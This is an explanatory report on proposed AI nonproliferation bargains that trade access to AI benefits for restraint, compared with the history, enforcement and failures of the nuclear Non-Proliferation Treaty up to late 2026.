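# Trading access to AI benefits for restraint: nonproliferation bargains and benefit-sharing in AI agreements

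## What would states trade in a nonproliferation bargain on AI?

A nonproliferation bargain is an agreement in which most states give up a dangerous technology in return for a share of its benefits. The standard example is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and keep access to civilian nuclear technology. In 2024 and 2025, several writers proposed similar arrangements for artificial intelligence. Their plans differ considerably, but they share the idea that a state will be more willing to refrain from building the most advanced AI, or to accept strict rules on building it, if it can count on using what others build.

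### Frontier AI and who builds it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A company trains such a model by using thousands of specialised chips over months to adjust its weights, the hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Whoever holds the weights can run and alter the model. Training and running a model both use compute, the computing power of those chips. Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations.

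A company can let outsiders use a model in two ways. With hosted access, the model stays on the company's servers and users send requests over the internet, so the company can monitor, limit or end the use. With an open-weight model, the company publishes the weights for anyone to download, and nobody can take back a downloaded copy. Hosted access is therefore safer to offer, but a government that relies on it can lose it overnight.

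Companies in the United States and China do most of the world's frontier AI development, mainly because it is so expensive. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, noted that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much compute to train as its GPT-2 (2×10²⁵ FLOP against 2×10²¹). Belfield projected that another increase of that size by 2030 would need tens of millions of top-end chips, five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars, which few governments could raise, let alone companies.

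The chips also come through a very narrow supply chain. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) reported that the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricated 90 percent of advanced AI chips and that a single Dutch firm, ASML, made the lithography machines needed to produce them. Belfield counted one to three companies worldwide at many steps of the chain. By comparison, each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. American export controls shut China out of much of the chip supply chain, but China has other strengths. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out in *the free world must prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that China had built roughly as much new electricity-generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total.

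A bargain is conceivable only because a handful of suppliers can reward members with chips and deny them to everyone else. It also depends on more compute continuing to produce better models, an assumption Belfield states openly. If better algorithms, or training spread over many small sites, let a group with modest means reach the frontier, the suppliers lose much of their leverage.

### Inducement and aid

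Benefit sharing means deliberately spreading AI's economic or social gains across borders faster than markets would. A government may do this as aid, which responds to need, or as an inducement, which it offers in exchange for restraint. The easiest way to tell them apart is that an inducement stops if the receiving state starts training its own frontier model, while aid continues. Aid should go first to the poorest countries, few of which could build frontier AI anyway. Inducements are useful only if they reach states that might otherwise build such systems or help others do so. Many of these are middle powers, meaning states other than the United States and China that have substantial economic or technical weight.

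In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, treats the benefits of AI both as something owed to poorer countries and as something to bargain with. He writes that it would be "a terrible moral failure" if AI enriched the developed world and did little for the rest, but later describes the same benefits as a "carrot" that a coalition of democracies could offer countries that support it. These positions are hard to reconcile. If rich countries owe everyone an AI-designed malaria vaccine, they cannot decently withhold it from a government that refuses their terms, so they cannot trade it. A bargain would have to offer things that a giver may acceptably refuse, such as data-centre capacity or early use of the newest models.

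### Five versions of the bargain

Every proposal of this kind has to settle what a joining state gives up, what it receives, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach. Amodei, Aschenbrenner, O'Keefe and Belfield each answer at least some of these questions. A fifth plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a halt that would bind every country. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation whose researchers think that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could well cause human extinction.

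| Proposal | What joiners give up | What they receive | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Rivals stop competing with the democracies; other states lend political support | The benefits of powerful AI; for rivals, also no fight with a superior foe | No inspectorate named | Not spelled out; the coalition keeps military superiority |
| Aschenbrenner | Rivals accept nonproliferation and safety norms once the US has clearly won | Noninterference and the peaceful benefits of superintelligence | No inspectorate named | Not spelled out; the US uses its lead to enforce the norms |
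| O'Keefe | Freedom to regulate frontier AI loosely or to supply outsiders | A menu running from subsidised model access to cash | An international body, fellow members and national intelligence services | Expulsion, then loss of frontier chips and software |
| Belfield | Freedom to leave frontier AI unregulated | Advanced chips | An International AI Agency | No imports of advanced chips |
| Scher and colleagues | Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and some research | Continued use of existing AI, security, and AI infrastructure for permitted uses | The US and China, each independently, and a technical body | Sanctions, visa bans and, if needed, disruption of the project |

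Under the nuclear treaty, a few states keep the dangerous technology and the many that forgo it receive something in return. Each of the five proposals differs from this model. Amodei and Aschenbrenner ask for abstention mainly from rivals such as China. Amodei asks other states to support a strategy of promoting democracy, and likens the exchange to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 initiative to share civilian nuclear technology. O'Keefe and Belfield would let companies in member states build frontier models if those states regulate them to a common standard, while non-members would go without. Scher and colleagues ask every state, including the two that lead, to accept the same restraint.

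Relatively little has been written about what a middle power would get for staying out of the AI race. O'Keefe's proposal goes furthest, in that the states that gain most from AI would have to contribute, and recipients would choose among several forms of benefit and help write the commitments from the start. O'Keefe argues for this on practical grounds, because some governments in the Global South feel that the nuclear agency's sharing programmes fell short of what they promised, and China may offer technology with fewer conditions. Belfield proposes a simpler inducement, which is to let a state import state-of-the-art chips if its regulation passes inspection. The state needs these chips both to train frontier models and to run them at scale.

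The MIRI draft offers something different, because it would stop the frontier from advancing. It would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, less than some existing models used. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 4×10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5×10²⁴. People could keep using such models, but nobody could train another at that scale. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The draft would also restrict some AI research, because better algorithms get more capability from the same compute.

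Under such a halt, no state falls further behind, which removes one of the main grievances a bargain has to compensate for. But the halt also leaves no new frontier benefits to share, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of beneficial capabilities among the costs of their plan. They expect that most governments will join because of a growing fear of superintelligence, with access to infrastructure as an added incentive and sanctions for those that refuse. Access to infrastructure seems a weak incentive for a government that does not share this fear.

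There is sharper disagreement about when to offer a bargain. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that any treaty signed while the race is close would collapse, because if a lead of a few months is decisive, each side gains too much by cheating. He thinks the arms control of the 1980s was stable because both superpowers kept thousands of warheads, so neither could get far enough ahead by cheating to matter. He therefore wants the United States to win first and make its offer once rivals know they cannot catch up. The plan is weakest before that point, when a government that expects to receive the loser's terms has good reason to steal weights or sabotage data centres. Aschenbrenner himself predicts "tremendous" incentives for first strikes.

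Scher and colleagues worry about secret projects too, and conclude that states should agree early. The longer states wait, the more AI chips will have spread and the more AI may be speeding up its own development, and both make monitoring harder. They also think a partial halt would gain little time. In November 2025 they estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but no one else was bound to, they estimated that the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

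Much depends on whether inspectors could find a hidden training run soon enough. Scher and colleagues believe they could, because frontier work needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips whose manufacture is easy to track. O'Keefe is less sure, and admits that nobody knows how well checks built into the chips would withstand a well-resourced adversary.

O'Keefe raises a problem with his own plan. Benefits have to be large enough to attract members, but a state that has received chips or weights could leave the agreement, keep them, and be better placed to build what it had promised not to build. Belfield's plan looks the most exposed to this problem because chips are the benefit it offers. Expulsion is also a weaker threat against a state that can make its own chips. O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies should join, and concedes that if China builds an independent chip industry,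 the scheme would be seriously weakened unless China were a member.

### Where diplomacy stood in December 2026

The two frontier states, the United States and China, are talking but have agreed on little that would constrain either. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI for November, though *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs. In Shenzhen on November 19, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the next day that the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions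 that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). In these accounts, neither government offers the other access to AI in return for restraint. The United States had tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting.

Britain has the most ambitious multilateral plan. By September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham had said that the country would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to act as an honest broker for a global agreement on AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On November 30 Burnham named the plan the Manchester Compact and gave it four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out. Humans should be able to tell when AI is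 going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be able to trust that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models, is to publish details of new standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

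As announced, the compact has the beginnings of a checking system but no other part of a bargain. Burnham did not ask any state to forgo frontier AI and named no penalty for a breach. The closest thing to a benefit is an offer to open the institute's capabilities and expertise to other countries, which counts as aid because Burnham attached no condition to it. The compact also depends on the United States and China, the two governments with the most to give up. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs both on board.

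No agreement in force appears to trade guaranteed access to AI benefits for abstention from frontier development. The closest real dealings are American chip sales to Gulf states. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* urged Washington to impose clear conditions on the Emirati and Saudi buyers. A larger deal may require a crisis. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that a crisis could make significant international governance possible if decision-makers are well prepared, and recommends that governments, institutions and companies develop "off-the-shelf" treaty frameworks beforehand. Scher and colleagues have already drafted a full agreement, with stages leading from present conditions to a final halt.

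## How did the nuclear bargain work?

The NPT opened for signature in 1968, came into force in 1970 and now has 191 parties, five of which may keep nuclear weapons. *Three Strikes* (2026), a commentary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, sets out the usual account of the treaty's exchange, often called the grand bargain. In this account, the other states forgo nuclear weapons in return for civilian nuclear technology and a commitment from the five to pursue disarmament. The treaty's wording only partly supports this account, and scholars disagree about whether the exchange is why states joined.

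### What the articles exchange

The first two of the treaty's eleven articles contain the restraint, according to the full text on the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs page *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help any other state make them. Under Article II, the non-nuclear states promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire such weapons. Article I required a concession from the United States. According to *Into the bargain*, a dissertation on nuclear diplomacy from 1958 to 1970, President Johnson gave up a planned multilateral nuclear force for NATO to get the treaty.

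Under Article III, every non-nuclear state must accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities, through an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Safeguards are inspections and accounting to check that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons. The nuclear-weapon states don't have to accept them. All parties also promise to export nuclear material and specialised equipment to non-nuclear states only where safeguards apply.

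Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty sets out, in vague terms, what states receive in return for restraint. It recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy for states that comply with Articles I and II, and it commits all parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. It specifies no quantities, prices or dates, so a government that fails to get a reactor would struggle to prove a breach. Article V is more exact. It promises states without nuclear weapons the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, for uses such as excavation, at the lowest possible charge and with no charge for research and development, but a trade in these explosions never developed.

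Article VI contains the disarmament promise. Each party, not just the five nuclear-weapon states, undertakes to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. The duty is to negotiate, and the only deadline is "an early date". The drafters did set specific deadlines for safeguards. Under Article III, a state that joined at the start had 180 days to open safeguards talks and then 18 months to bring an agreement into force.

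Article IX of the treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. A state that exploded its first bomb later, as India did, can join only by giving the bomb up. Changing this rule would require an amendment, which any of the five can veto under Article VIII.

Article X lets a state withdraw on three months' notice if the state itself decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It also called for a conference after 25 years, at which a majority would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for fixed periods. On May 11, 1995, the parties chose to extend it indefinitely. They also adopted a resolution, summarised by the website America's Best History, calling for a Middle East free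 of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. Before then, the non-nuclear majority could have offered short renewals and made each one depend on progress towards disarmament. Afterwards, the main threat left to a dissatisfied state was to withdraw alone, and CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* counts only one withdrawal, by North Korea.

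### Why did states join?

On June 12, 1968, the UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, according to the American Society of International Law's reprint of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1969). The roll call published by the IAEA shows Argentina, Brazil, France and India among the abstainers. Argentina's representatives called the treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50*. But *Into the bargain* credits the non-nuclear states with writing their own preferences into the text, and concludes that Soviet-American cooperation was necessary for the treaty but not sufficient.

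States negotiated for Articles IV and VI, but this does not prove that they joined because of them. *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Verdier 2008) models what it would take to get different states to join. The model starts with two rival neighbours. A state gains z if it alone has the bomb, loses z if only its neighbour has it, and pays c to build one. The nuclear powers offer each neighbour a payment, a, for giving up the bomb, and impose a sanction, d, on a state that refuses. Under the participation condition, a state joins only if this leaves it at least as well off as its outside option, which is the best it can do by staying out.

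Suppose the neighbour arms. A state that joins ends up with a − z, and a state that refuses ends up with −c − d. Joining is worthwhile if

a ≥ z − c − d.

The condition is the same if the neighbour disarms. With invented numbers, if the rivalry is worth 10, a bomb costs 4 and the sanction costs 1, the payment must be at least 5. A state with no serious rival needs no payment.

A single treaty offers everyone the same terms, so terms generous enough for the most threatened state would give all the others more than they need. Verdier shows that the nuclear powers do better with a modest treaty for states that are easy to satisfy, separate deals for harder cases, and exclusion and sanctions for the hardest. Membership roughly fits this pattern. Mexico, Peru, Senegal and Morocco ratified quickly on the treaty's terms alone. South Korea was a harder case. It planned to buy a French plant for separating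 plutonium, and the United States got the purchase cancelled by threatening to stop supplying fuel and equipment for a reactor under construction and promising to keep its troops in the country. Israel, India and Pakistan never signed.

Verdier then tested the argument on ratification dates for up to 157 countries. At any given time, a state with a formal defence guarantee from a superpower ratified at a rate 71 percent higher than a similar state without one. For a state in a long-running military rivalry, the rate was 41 percent lower. A large increase in American aid (one standard deviation) raised it by only 4 percent. Contrary to the argument, Latin American members of the Rio Pact, a defence treaty with the United States, were slower to ratify, and Verdier has no ready explanation.

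These figures suggest that security mattered more than payment, but they don't settle the question. The data cover American economic and military aid in general, so the test does not measure the value of access to reactors and fuel. The South Korean case also shows that Washington could use civilian technology as pressure, because once a country depended on American fuel, Washington could threaten to cut off the supply. Bell and colleagues (2023) count the American civilian nuclear industry, along with military and economic strength, among the sources of power that let Washington change other governments' calculations.

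The grand-bargain account tends to leave out another inducement, the prospect that a state's neighbours would also forgo nuclear weapons. This was what Sweden wanted from a treaty. Its prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States in 1963 that Sweden could build nuclear weapons quickly but did not want to, and that its choice would depend on whether West Germany acquired them. Kaplow (2014) likewise treats nonproliferation as a problem of reciprocity, in which each state's willingness to comply depends on whether others do.

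*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) combines these motives in a game-theoretic model. Most states comply voluntarily because they would rather forgo the bomb than live among many nuclear powers. A few want the bomb regardless, and if they get it, others may follow. The superpowers therefore have to coerce these states, which is feasible only because there are so few of them. The superpowers also have to act together, because if the United States restrained its allies while the Soviet Union let its own allies acquire the bomb, the United States would bear the burden and the Soviet Union would gain the advantage. Coe and Vaynman documented such collusion in the treaty's negotiation and enforcement, and found support for their predictions in data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply.

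Historians have questioned why the superpowers started to cooperate. Coe and Vaynman point to the trouble that newly nuclear France and China caused their respective allies. In Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), a collection of reviews, the historian Leopoldo Nuti gives more weight to Soviet fears about Germany and to strategic parity, the point at which the Soviet Union could threaten the United States as seriously as the United States could threaten it. On either account, the superpowers had their own reasons to stop the spread of the bomb, apart from anything they owed the other signatories.

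There is only weak evidence that the disarmament promise kept states in the treaty. Scheinman (2021) describes a long dispute over whether progress on arms control affects other states' decisions to seek nuclear weapons or accept tighter rules. Arms control supporters tend to think it does, and others are less sure.

### Did the treaty restrain its members?

Few members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) have built nuclear weapons, but many never wanted them. Such governments give up little by joining and gain access to nuclear technology, so simply comparing members with non-members would overstate the treaty's effect. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the American think tank CSIS, explains this problem. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six linked membership with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

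*Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, is the most serious attempt to deal with this self-selection. Treating each country in each year as a separate observation, they matched treaty members with non-members that had similar measurable characteristics, including an estimated likelihood of ratifying. A regression on the matched sample estimated the annual probability of pursuing nuclear weapons at 6.65 percent for non-members and 1.14 percent for members.

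Matching can only correct for what researchers can measure, and governments that want a bomb have strong reason to hide it. If governments that secretly wanted one tended to stay out of the treaty, researchers would credit the treaty with a difference that already existed. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their result. CSIS calls their work the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that statistics can ever fully settle the question. It seems reasonable to conclude that the treaty restrained some members, but to put little trust in the exact ratio.

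Even a precise estimate of the treaty's effect would not show which part of the treaty caused it. Members received civilian technology, but they also accepted inspectors, and their neighbours also promised not to build nuclear weapons. Inspection is a strong candidate, since CSIS notes that no state has produced nuclear weapons while under the treaty's safeguards. The 2016 result therefore supports the idea that an agreement can hold states to a promise, but it provides much less evidence about whether offering technology can persuade them to make that promise.

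### The 2026 review conference

The parties meet roughly every five years to review the treaty. The eleventh conference closed in New York on May 22, 2026, without an agreed outcome, as the conferences of 2015 and 2022 had. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reported that the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the final draft forward because he saw no consensus. A major obstacle was a sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear facilities.

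Regional disputes also caused the earlier failures. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, a goal the parties had endorsed in 1995. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. Goodman (2026) concludes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that review conferences should not focus on such issues, even if they cannot ignore them.

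Regional quarrels prevented agreement on a document, but the draft had already lost much of its content on disarmament. The five nuclear-weapon states accused one another of dangerous build-ups, yet worked together to remove commitments that would have bound them. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that they forced out language calling on them to begin disarmament negotiations, or even to pursue discussions urgently. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists other losses, including the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely. Many non-nuclear states had wanted stronger commitments, but since 1995 they have lacked the bargaining power to get them.

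New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) reports that the two countries have no agreed limits for the first time since 1972, and argues that none of the NPT's five recognized nuclear-weapon states can credibly claim to be meeting Article VI. Kimball writes as an arms-control advocate, but a more favorable reading is hard to support because no nuclear-armed states are negotiating reductions.

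The non-nuclear states have a much better record. The great majority have kept their promise, although Iran breached its safeguards obligations and North Korea left the treaty. In the 1960s officials feared that dozens of states would soon have the bomb, and NTI credits the treaty and the wider system around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear powers. The treaty remains in force, although the nuclear states have not done most of what they promised.

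That imbalance counts against the simplest version of the grand bargain. If states had forgone nuclear weapons only in return for disarmament, more of them should have left the treaty by now. Many may have stayed because alliances, neighbours' restraint and fear of punishment gave them enough reason. The failure to disarm may also be damaging the treaty slowly. Kaplow found that states' compliance depends on the regime's track record. After the conference, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the nuclear-weapon states not to assume that others would keep their side of the bargain regardless.

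### Where the AI case differs

Writers on AI governance often draw on nuclear history, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is general-purpose, digital and hard to detect, that private companies develop it, and that experts disagree about its risks. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the cases differ, because it shows which nuclear policies would fail for AI. Several of these differences directly affect the trade of AI benefits for restraint.

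A state that gave up nuclear weapons under the treaty kept its right to nuclear power. Weapons and power stations share materials and know-how, but they are separate products. A frontier AI model, by contrast, is a single product with military, scientific and commercial uses. A government that chooses not to develop one gives up a place in a major industry as well as a possible weapon, and a defence guarantee would make up for only part of that loss. In Verdier's terms, z is larger and has an economic component, so the compensation must be larger too.

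Forgoing AI may also mean giving up more each year. The 1967 cut-off worked because a nuclear explosion is unmistakable and a country either has a bomb or does not. Frontier AI has no such event, and whatever capability negotiators chose as the line, the states allowed to continue would soon be far beyond it unless they stopped as well. A government that found the terms acceptable at signing might find them intolerable five years later, and Article IV's open-ended promise of exchange would be a poor model for keeping that government supplied with AI benefits.

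Sweden's reason for restraint may also be mostly missing for AI. Governments understood what a neighbour's bomb could do to them, but far fewer think that a neighbour's AI model threatens their survival, so the neighbour's promise to abstain is worth less. This matters in Coe and Vaynman's model because enforcement is feasible only if most states want the agreement anyway. With fewer willing states, the leading states would have to pay or coerce many more governments. A widely shared fear of AI would change this, which is why the MIRI researchers expect it to be the main reason states join their proposed halt.

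Inspection under an AI agreement would have to work at least as well as it does for nuclear material. In Verdier's model, part of the penalty needed to deter cheating is proportional to q/(1 − q), where q is the chance that inspectors miss a cheat. That part becomes nine times as large if inspectors go from missing half of all cheats to missing nine in ten. Chips are easier to inspect because they are physical and countable, but copied weights and better algorithms leave much less for an inspector to find than a uranium plant does. The governments that made the Article I promise also controlled the weapons they agreed not to transfer, whereas an AI treaty would need each frontier state to control what its private developers sell, publish or fail to protect.

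The bargain also depended on the relationship between the leading powers. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose 2025 study Hatz reviews, say it did so because it believed the plan would lock in American dominance. They argue that the NPT became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to limit the further spread of nuclear weapons. This history weighs against Aschenbrenner's plan to win the AI race first and offer terms afterwards. He could answer that the Soviet Union refused because it expected to catch up, as it did in 1949, and that a rival with no such hope would accept. But for that to work, both the United States and China would have to be convinced that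 the American lead was permanent.

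## Why did some states refuse, break or leave the nuclear treaty?

The treaty failed with only a few countries, but they were the ones that mattered most. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons. Iraq, Libya and North Korea joined and cheated, and North Korea then left. Iran is still a member in December 2026, but inspectors have seen almost nothing of its nuclear programme since February. Most of these governments had a dangerous enemy and no ally they trusted to deal with it, and reactors and fuel do not solve that problem.

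### The states that never joined

India refused to sign the treaty, which its diplomats called discriminatory because it didn't limit the nuclear powers' own arsenals. They had asked for such limits during the negotiations in the 1960s. India also faced a threat from China, which defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964. In 1967 an Indian envoy asked the nuclear powers for a guarantee against nuclear attack but didn't get one. India exploded a device in 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and tested weapons in 1998.

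Pakistan refused to sign because of India, and its governments said repeatedly that they would sign if India did. In 1971 Pakistan lost the territory that became Bangladesh in a war with India, and its leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, started a nuclear weapons programme within weeks. The United States tried both payment and punishment, giving Pakistan billions of dollars in the 1980s, when it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan, and cutting off most of the aid in 1990, after the Soviet army had left. Pakistan continued the weapons programme throughout.

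Israel had neighbours that rejected its existence and no defence treaty with the United States. It built a reactor at Dimona with French help and has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. In 1969 President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached a private understanding under which the United States stopped pressing Israel to sign the treaty and Israel neither tested a weapon nor announced one.

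Staying out of the treaty limited India's access to nuclear trade. After India's 1974 test, exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and from 1992 its members would not sell reactors or fuel to any state the treaty classed as non-nuclear unless all its facilities were open to inspection. India ran short of uranium. In 2005 President Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced a deal under which India would put 14 of its 22 power reactors under IAEA safeguards and continue its pause on testing. The other eight would remain outside safeguards, and India accepted no limit on making material for bombs. In September 2008, under heavy American pressure, the suppliers' group exempted India from its rule, and Congress approved the deal weeks later.

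Supporters argued that three decades of exclusion had not disarmed India and that inspecting most of its reactors was better than inspecting few. Critics replied that India had obtained the main civilian benefit of membership without giving up any warheads, and that imported fuel would free its own uranium for weapons. Both points seem right. Pakistan asked for the same terms, but Washington gave them only to India, which it wanted as a counterweight to China. In Verdier's model, such an exemption lowers d, the expected sanction for refusing, mainly for large states whose absence does the most damage. India still waited 34 years for it. A comparable exclusion from advanced chips would hurt a state much more, if suppliers could keep it up for that long.

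### Iraq and Libya

Iraq ratified the treaty in 1969. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a site IAEA inspectors visited regularly. They had checked the material Iraq declared but had little means of looking for undeclared material. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. Many states have accepted it. Iran signed it but never ratified it. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) explains that without the protocol, inspectors can in practice examine only what a government has declared.

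Libya, which joined the treaty in 1975, bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Western intelligence services uncovered the purchases, but inspectors learned of them only when Libya confessed in 2003. The network sold to anyone who could pay, whether or not they had signed the treaty.

### North Korea and the Agreed Framework

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 because the Soviet Union made membership a condition of selling it power reactors, which it never delivered. North Korea put off inspections until 1992, years past the treaty's deadline, and the inspectors then found that its account of its plutonium did not match their samples. When the IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites, North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would withdraw, then suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect.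 In 1994 it unloaded fuel from one of its own reactors that contained enough plutonium for several bombs. The United States considered bombing the reactor, but a visit by former president Jimmy Carter reopened talks.

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on October 21, 1994. North Korea froze its small reactor, its reprocessing plant and two larger reactors under construction, with inspectors present. In return, the United States promised to arrange two modern power reactors by a target date of 2003, and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was running. The order of steps let each side hold something back. North Korea did not have to account for its past plutonium until the key nuclear components were due for delivery, or finish dismantling its old facilities until both new reactors were complete.

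Both sides soon fell short of their commitments. Republicans opposed to the deal won control of Congress the next month, and fuel oil often arrived late. South Korea and Japan were to pay most of the cost of the reactors, but builders did not pour the first concrete until August 2002. North Korea was secretly acquiring enrichment technology with help from Khan's network. American officials confronted it in October 2002 and said that it admitted this, but North Korea later denied it. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments in November, and North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On January 10, 2003, it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

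The framework's plutonium freeze held for eight years, and North Korea never finished the two larger reactors, which by American estimates could have yielded material for about 30 bombs a year. The deal therefore delayed the plutonium route, which inspectors were watching, but did little about uranium enrichment. Critics say it rewarded North Korea for cheating and that the cheating continued. Nobody can know whether prompt delivery of the promised benefits would have changed the outcome.

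North Korea's legal status under the treaty remains unclear. According to DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026), other governments generally treat North Korea as having left, while some UN documents describe its status as uncertain. The usual count of 191 parties includes it.

### The Iran deal

Iran ratified the treaty in 1970. In 2002 an exile group revealed nuclear facilities that Iran had hidden from the IAEA, and from 2006 the Security Council imposed sanctions. In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran mostly received relief from sanctions, whereas North Korea had been promised new technology.

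According to the Congressional Research Service, the deal allowed Iran to enrich uranium to at most 3.67 percent, keep up to 300 kilograms of it in gas form (uranium hexafluoride) and use up to 5,060 of its oldest type of centrifuge for enrichment. Iran also disabled the core of a reactor that could have produced plutonium for weapons. Sanctions relief began in January 2016, after the IAEA verified that Iran had taken the required steps.

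President Trump took the United States out of the Iran nuclear deal on May 8, 2018, and restored American sanctions. His administration objected that the deal did too little to restrict Iran's nuclear work and did not cover its missiles or its part in regional conflicts. Iran was complying at the time and, according to official reports from the IAEA and the remaining parties, continued to comply until July 2019. It then began to exceed the limits, citing Paragraph 26 of the deal, which recorded Iran's position that renewed sanctions would be grounds to stop performing "in whole or in part". Britain, France and Germany rejected that argument. In February 2021 Iran ended the extra monitoring the deal had required. It later enriched some uranium to 60 percent, a short technical step from the 90 percent used in weapons. The IAEA puts Iran's stockpile of uranium gas enriched above 2 percent at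 around 6,650 kilograms.

The Iran nuclear deal had an unusual enforcement clause, known as snapback. If a participant reported a serious breach, sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that. When the United States tried to use the clause in 2020, the Council's president replied that the country had no standing because it had left the deal. Britain, France and Germany used it in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, though Russia and China dispute that this was lawful.

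On June 12, 2025, the IAEA board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined in, striking enrichment plants. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July, agreed to new inspection procedures in September, and cancelled them in November. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began a wider war, and almost all inspections stopped.

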